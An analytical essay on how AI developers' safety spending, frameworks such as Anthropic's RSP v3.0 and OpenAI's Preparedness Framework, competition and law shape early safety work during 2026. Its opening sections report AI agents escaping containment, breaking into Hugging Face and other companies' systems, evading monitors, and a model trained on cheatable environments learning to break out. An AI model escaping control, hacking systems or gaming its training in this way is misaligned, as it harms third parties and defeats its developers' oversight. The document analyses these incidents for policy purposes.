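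OpenAI's findings in September support the same conclusion. During the pause, it set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Fixing the configuration mistakes, at least, required no new discovery, so OpenAI could have looked for them before the pause.

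The most direct evidence about prevention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it knew a model could cheat. In simulations of the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Careful checking of environments therefore probably prevents some dangerous behaviour. But the experiment used only flawed environments, which were a minority in Anthropic's normal mix, and another AI model simulated every action. We also can't tell from it what the checking was worth in money or days.

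The incidents are much weaker evidence, because nobody can know what would have happened if developers had spent more. Anthropic comes closest to having spent early. It had 150 engineers on security and related work from April, and its models still entered real companies' systems during external tests. Anthropic says the April work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Spending more on the same plan might have protected the model weights better without closing that gap.

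More testing of the models might not have helped either. Anthropic says it saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. In 2025, before the need for that exercise was obvious, it would have been one of many possible tests.

OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the company was planning stronger infrastructure, limits on outbound data and better monitoring. It was still strengthening similar measures after July. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI spent too little on them, spread them too thinly, or chose good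 measures that happened to miss the routes the agents found.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised early investment in measurement and safeguards for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group that still needed research. The July agents worked for days and got around the barriers meant to contain them, which resembles both subjects in the research group. If OpenAI had doubled its budget in proportion to its 2025 priorities, much of the money would have gone to other dangers.

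Strengthening a company's systems is easier to justify in hindsight, when people know which part failed. Suppose that strengthening one part costs $20 million and a pause costs $200 million (both figures are invented). The work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 10 percentage points. But a year before the failure, five parts may look equally likely to fail. Strengthening all five costs $100 million, which is justified on the company's own costs only if it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 50 points. Including the cost to outsiders lowers that threshold by an unknown amount.

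OpenAI would also have incurred part of the 2026 cost even if no agent had broken into Hugging Face, because it would still have needed strong isolation for models as capable as Astra. Earlier work would therefore have avoided the disruption but not the whole cost. Some of that work might have been less effective, because the agents that searched for weaknesses in September were presumably better at it than any OpenAI could have used a year earlier.

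The public cases are also a biased sample. Companies publish long accounts of incidents and the pauses that follow, but a company whose early spending prevented an incident has none to report and may not know it prevented one.

OpenAI's two pauses allow a rough comparison within one company. The first followed a break-in that had lasted for days. The second came after several weeks of work on isolation and monitoring, when a model escaped and gained limited internet access before OpenAI contained it. In the red-teaming that followed, the company found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The August work may have made the September failure smaller and cheaper, but the difference could also be luck, since the September model exploited a different mistake and two incidents are too few to tell.

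## How commitments and competition shape the effort

Precautions tend to lose staff and attention to projects with a release date, because everyone in a company notices when a product launch slips, while the incidents that early security work prevents can't be counted. The first safety frameworks were partly an attempt to fix this by making the release date depend on the precautions.

### One deadline for safety and product teams

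If a company has promised not to release a model until its filters work, a late filter holds up the launch just as a late product feature would. That gives product managers a reason to lend engineers to the filter team, and executives a reason to ask how the work is going. This is the forcing-function argument, which Anthropic lists first among the ways it had hoped its 2023 policy would work. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the protections became too hard for one company to provide alone.

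The argument holds even if companies can break their promises. Karnofsky, who helped devise the first frameworks, expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. He thinks most of the pressure inside Anthropic came from staff knowing that leadership backed a public goal. Anyone who put the goal at risk met objections, and the dispute could go to a senior manager.

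The work on weapons filters supports him, and Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 standard in place at reasonable cost. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar policies since 2023. (They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, but the views are their own.) A policy is easier to copy than the pressure behind it, though, and SaferAI gave most of these frameworks low scores.

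### When the target looks out of reach

A shared deadline helps only if staff think they can meet it. Karnofsky saw no realistic way for Anthropic to meet the ASL-4 requirements in time without a pause, so the company's planning for them was vague. Yet its leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years.

Anthropic would then have to stop unless it concluded that its models had not crossed the thresholds, or that its protections were good enough. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such conclusions. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he was glad to remove the pressure.

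This pressure is more dangerous when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose staff think there is a 40 per cent chance that it has. Managers can reasonably act on that estimate if crossing the threshold means adding a filter, but if it means halting development for years, they will want much stronger evidence and can probably find a respectable argument for waiting. A stricter penalty can therefore make a company slower to admit that a model is dangerous.

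Even when the penalty is lighter, a company with products to sell and a reputation to protect still has reasons to play down a risk. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy gave automated research a "very low" rating. A higher rating would no longer have forced a pause, but METR found that the "very low" rating lacked adequate support. Outside review addresses this problem more directly, because the reviewers don't lose a product launch if they conclude the risk is high.

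### Choosing goals that a company can meet

Karnofsky thinks a public goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. The jailbreak goal turned out to be both ambitious and achievable. ASL-3 security was either ambitious or achievable, depending on how staff interpreted it, but not both, and ASL-4 was far from achievable.

"Robustly beneficial" is the hardest part of the test to apply, because a company can meet a difficult goal and still regret the effort. For example, making Claude very hard to jailbreak on a few weapons topics may be worth less than making it moderately hard to jailbreak on many topics. When Anthropic wrote its new goals, staff tried to imagine circumstances in which they would regret committing to each one.

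The obvious objection is that a company then chooses its own bar. Anthropic based its old policy on the danger and what would keep risk low, but it bases its new goals on what it can do. The most important protection may be one that everyone agrees is too hard, because the strength of a foreign intelligence service doesn't depend on what Anthropic's engineers can finish by next July.

Anthropic responds by publishing two lists, one of its own plans and one of what it thinks the whole industry would need to do, so readers can at least see the gap between them. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic describes the second list as what it would take to keep everyone safe. By Anthropic's own account, then, anything less is presumably not enough.

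As a partial remedy, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic promise a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals. It could also require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. These promises avoid one of Karnofsky's worries, that a company will commit to a particular protection and later find it chose badly. A staffing promise commits the company to effort rather than results, but an outsider could check it, and staff could move to a better project without breaking it.

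### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place, but made several changes to what it promised for stronger models:

- It removed the general promise to stop training or deployment if it could not keep risk acceptably low.
- It moved security at around SL4 from its own requirements to its recommendations for the industry.
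- It stopped defining future safety levels and instead called for developers to make a "strong argument" that risk was contained.
- It merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one, set at the higher level. It also dropped a promise to explain, at the lower level, how it had reduced the risks.
- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as hacking, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold.

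The last change looked badly timed five months later, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' systems. Mowshowitz had already objected to the change on the grounds that OpenAI and Google still treated hacking as a core risk.

The old promise to stop had never been absolute. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote, the second version broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression.

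### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint might not make the world safer. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the strongest models. It also cited the difficulty of proving danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher standards that it might be unable to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined those standards loosely enough to pass them, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

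The company feared a situation in which a pause would hand the lead to careless rivals, but it admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old promise until it did. Karnofsky opposed waiting because the old requirements were already distorting staff's work, and because a last-minute change would look much more like abandoning a promise under pressure. He also thought staff could not follow two plans at once, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make risk low.

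Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, though their first reaction to the new policy was negative and they still think the policy makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

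They also think a pause would have helped convince others that the danger was real. A company that stops earning money from a model because it thinks the model is dangerous is much more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Karnofsky expected the opposite effect in the politics of early 2026, with Anthropic looking alarmist and its rivals finding it easier to raise money and hire. He didn't rule out a pause in other circumstances. Who is right depends partly on the evidence a company could show when it paused, and for biology that evidence was still ambiguous.

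Mowshowitz is more critical. He reads the new policy as a plan that the company can change, with no requirements that a model must meet before release. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to stop training. An earlier version of the policy promised drills for pausing training, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 include none. If nobody expects to halt a training run, staff have little reason to rehearse doing so. Anthropic did stop some of its training for several weeks that summer, so it had not lost the ability altogether.

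### What roadmaps and risk reports put in its place

Anthropic replaced the promise to stop with two kinds of public document. One, the roadmap, lists dated goals that the company calls non-binding but promises to grade publicly. Missing a goal may embarrass executives and affect performance reviews, but it won't automatically stop a model. Karnofsky thinks specific, reachable goals may make up for the reduced pressure on staff.

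By October 2026 Anthropic had retired or completed four of the goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the company's own assessment of each.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal because it was already working on the problem |
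| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | "Broadly achieved" by Anthropic's account, without the physical controls |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to act | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with less adversarial testing than planned |

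The jailbreak result is encouraging for Karnofsky's theory. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could reach this goal, yet it finished 12 weeks early with no threat of a halt. But it already had a technical approach it expected to work, and the bounty hunters' results gave it a clear standard of comparison.

The constitution goal had no such comparison. Anthropic had planned regular checks of a sample of its training data and rewards, but stopped running them routinely because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping may have been a sensible use of staff time. Anthropic had also promised to try not to weaken goals just because it couldn't meet them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the shortfall in adversarial testing was a case of weakening a goal for that reason.

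Anthropic's risk reports describe the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify those risks. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed four ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong, including that models might be better at acting covertly than it believed. Karnofsky expects staff to be more candid in a document that can't automatically trigger a halt.

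Williams and Freund value these reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions in the same structured way, but they worry that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and also left out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A full report on a very dangerous model would not require a review, nor would a heavily redacted report on a weaker model.

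Anthropic tightened this a little in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The company still chooses which reviewers to propose. Its rules also let reviewers publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential details.

Mowshowitz thinks the deeper problem is the phrase "strong argument", because whoever writes the argument also decides whether it is strong. He found Anthropic's case about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 convincing, but he expects the company to keep accepting such cases after they stop convincing him. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. He concedes that a government with a veto over every release could abuse it, so he wants more concrete requirements until someone designs a trustworthy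 process.

### Why companies spend too little on their own

Competition would be a problem even if every company wrote excellent goals. Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not produce enough security. First, people outside the company bear most of the harm from weak security. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits may not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that don't.

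An example shows why these problems need different remedies. Suppose a protection costs a company $50 million and lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $200 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worth buying for society as a whole. If rivals don't buy it too, the company also loses $100 million in sales to them. (The size of the catastrophe is the one used earlier for weapons filters, and the other figures are invented.)

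| Share of the harm that the company bears | Expected loss it avoids | If rivals also buy the protection | If rivals don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Pays $50 million, so it doesn't buy | Pays $150 million, so it doesn't buy |
| 50% | $100 million | Pays $50 million, so it buys | Pays $150 million, so it doesn't buy |

In the top row, every company would buy the protection if the companies had an agreement and also had to pay for half the harm. An agreement alone would not be enough, because each company would still pay more than it gained. Making companies pay for half the harm would not be enough on its own if each expected the others not to buy the protection.

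Karnofsky doubts that AI developers can agree to hold back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and would race even if everyone else was willing to stop. If such a company expects to gain more from catching up than from avoiding harm, its rivals could not persuade it to hold back by promising to do the same.

Nevo proposes a government-led sprint towards SL5, under which no single company would have to pay the whole cost of development. Preparation would be cheaper for everyone, though a company would still lose productivity once it used the tools.

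### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what its rivals do. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
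| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weaker protections | No specific promise |

Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's table left out the last situation, which he considers the most likely. In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances, and by July it was promising to "strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision entirely to the company when competition gives it the most reason to continue.

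The first promise also gets weaker as rivals catch up, because a company's duty to delay ends when its lead is no longer significant. A company with a year's lead can spend six months on security and still be ahead. Companies therefore benefit from preparing early, since a delay of months is too short to build protections that take years.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets strict requirements but allows the company to loosen them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, starts from modest requirements and may tighten them. Before loosening its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

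OpenAI's approach gives its staff a better reason to prepare early, because they need the protections unless a rival changes the situation. But even if a company follows the rule about staying more protective, it could lower its protections to just above those of the least careful developer.

Adjusting safeguards to match rivals makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can download an equally capable model without filters, a determined attacker will use that one, and OpenAI's own filters prevent less harm. The same reasoning doesn't apply to harm caused by a company's own agents. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been just as harmful even if another laboratory had been less careful. A competitor clause should therefore cover filters and perhaps weight security, but not containment or monitoring.

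### A threshold declared under the new policy

Anthropic's policy was tested in November 2026, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. The policy's threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In an early November filing for investors, the company warned that it might soon meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a new version of the filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

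This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will judge risk more openly when an unwelcome answer doesn't force it to stop. Anthropic had revised the threshold twice since February, which might have looked like an attempt to avoid meeting it, but it still declared the threshold met. The filing also gave it an unusual reason to be frank, since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. One case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

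Acting on a forecast also helps a developer gain lead time. The declaration triggered plans that include central records of AI development, checks on models' behaviour and outside review of risk reports. The records were due in January 2027, so Anthropic would have been late if it had waited for a finished model to meet the threshold before starting them. It did not promise to reach SL4, the security level it recommends to the industry for such models.

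Anthropic slowed down anyway later in November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

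Amodei thought leading American companies were often only a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait. Its six-week delay would have used up half of a three-month lead. The delay is good evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise, though Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Anthropic's delay was longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses that year, though whether six weeks is significant is debatable.

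Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, adds that the founders had warned investors that safe development might require slower progress. Shareholders who buy after such a warning have less reason to complain about a delay, though they may still press for it to be short.

### Whether the law requires early work

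Laws could solve the problem in the spending example by making every company buy the same protection. So far they mostly require companies to write and publish their plans. New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice all call for frontier developers to have a framework on catastrophic risk. Anthropic counts this as a success for the voluntary policies that came first.

A duty to publish creates some early work. Before any model crosses a threshold, a company has to decide which dangers it will look for and who is responsible. SB 53 also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund compare to Anthropic's risk reports. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But a company could meet a publishing duty, and avoid breaking its commitments, with a framework that promises very little.

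California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which slightly strengthens this temptation by giving the company a reason to write a vague one. Even the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely change the figures in the spending example. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic called its roadmap goals non-binding because of legal risk. No direct evidence supports this, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it could have kept stricter promises in its voluntary policy.

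In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's legally enforceable promises are weakest during internal deployment, when models can already cause harm.

The EU code comes closer to requiring protections in advance. Companies that sign it promise to run lighter tests at set points during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. These commitments give safety staff a deadline before release. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code has some of the weakness that Mowshowitz sees in Anthropic's "strong argument".

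The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A signatory has to set these up whatever its models can do, so the accord would build institutional capacity early. But it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that fell behind its competitors could neglect it without being fined.

Amodei wants the law to go much further. Under the proposal that Mathur describes, companies would have to assess risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and regulators could block either step. A company would then need working tests and protections before it could start, and regulators, rather than the company itself, would enforce that deadline. Calvin thought an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress was less demanding. He thought it would override important state laws and make it very hard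 for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Karnofsky found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they are more likely to require practices that some company already follows. A developer that builds a protection early can therefore help make it compulsory for its rivals, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of going first. A developer that expects such a rule to hurt it may prefer that nobody shows an expensive protection can work.
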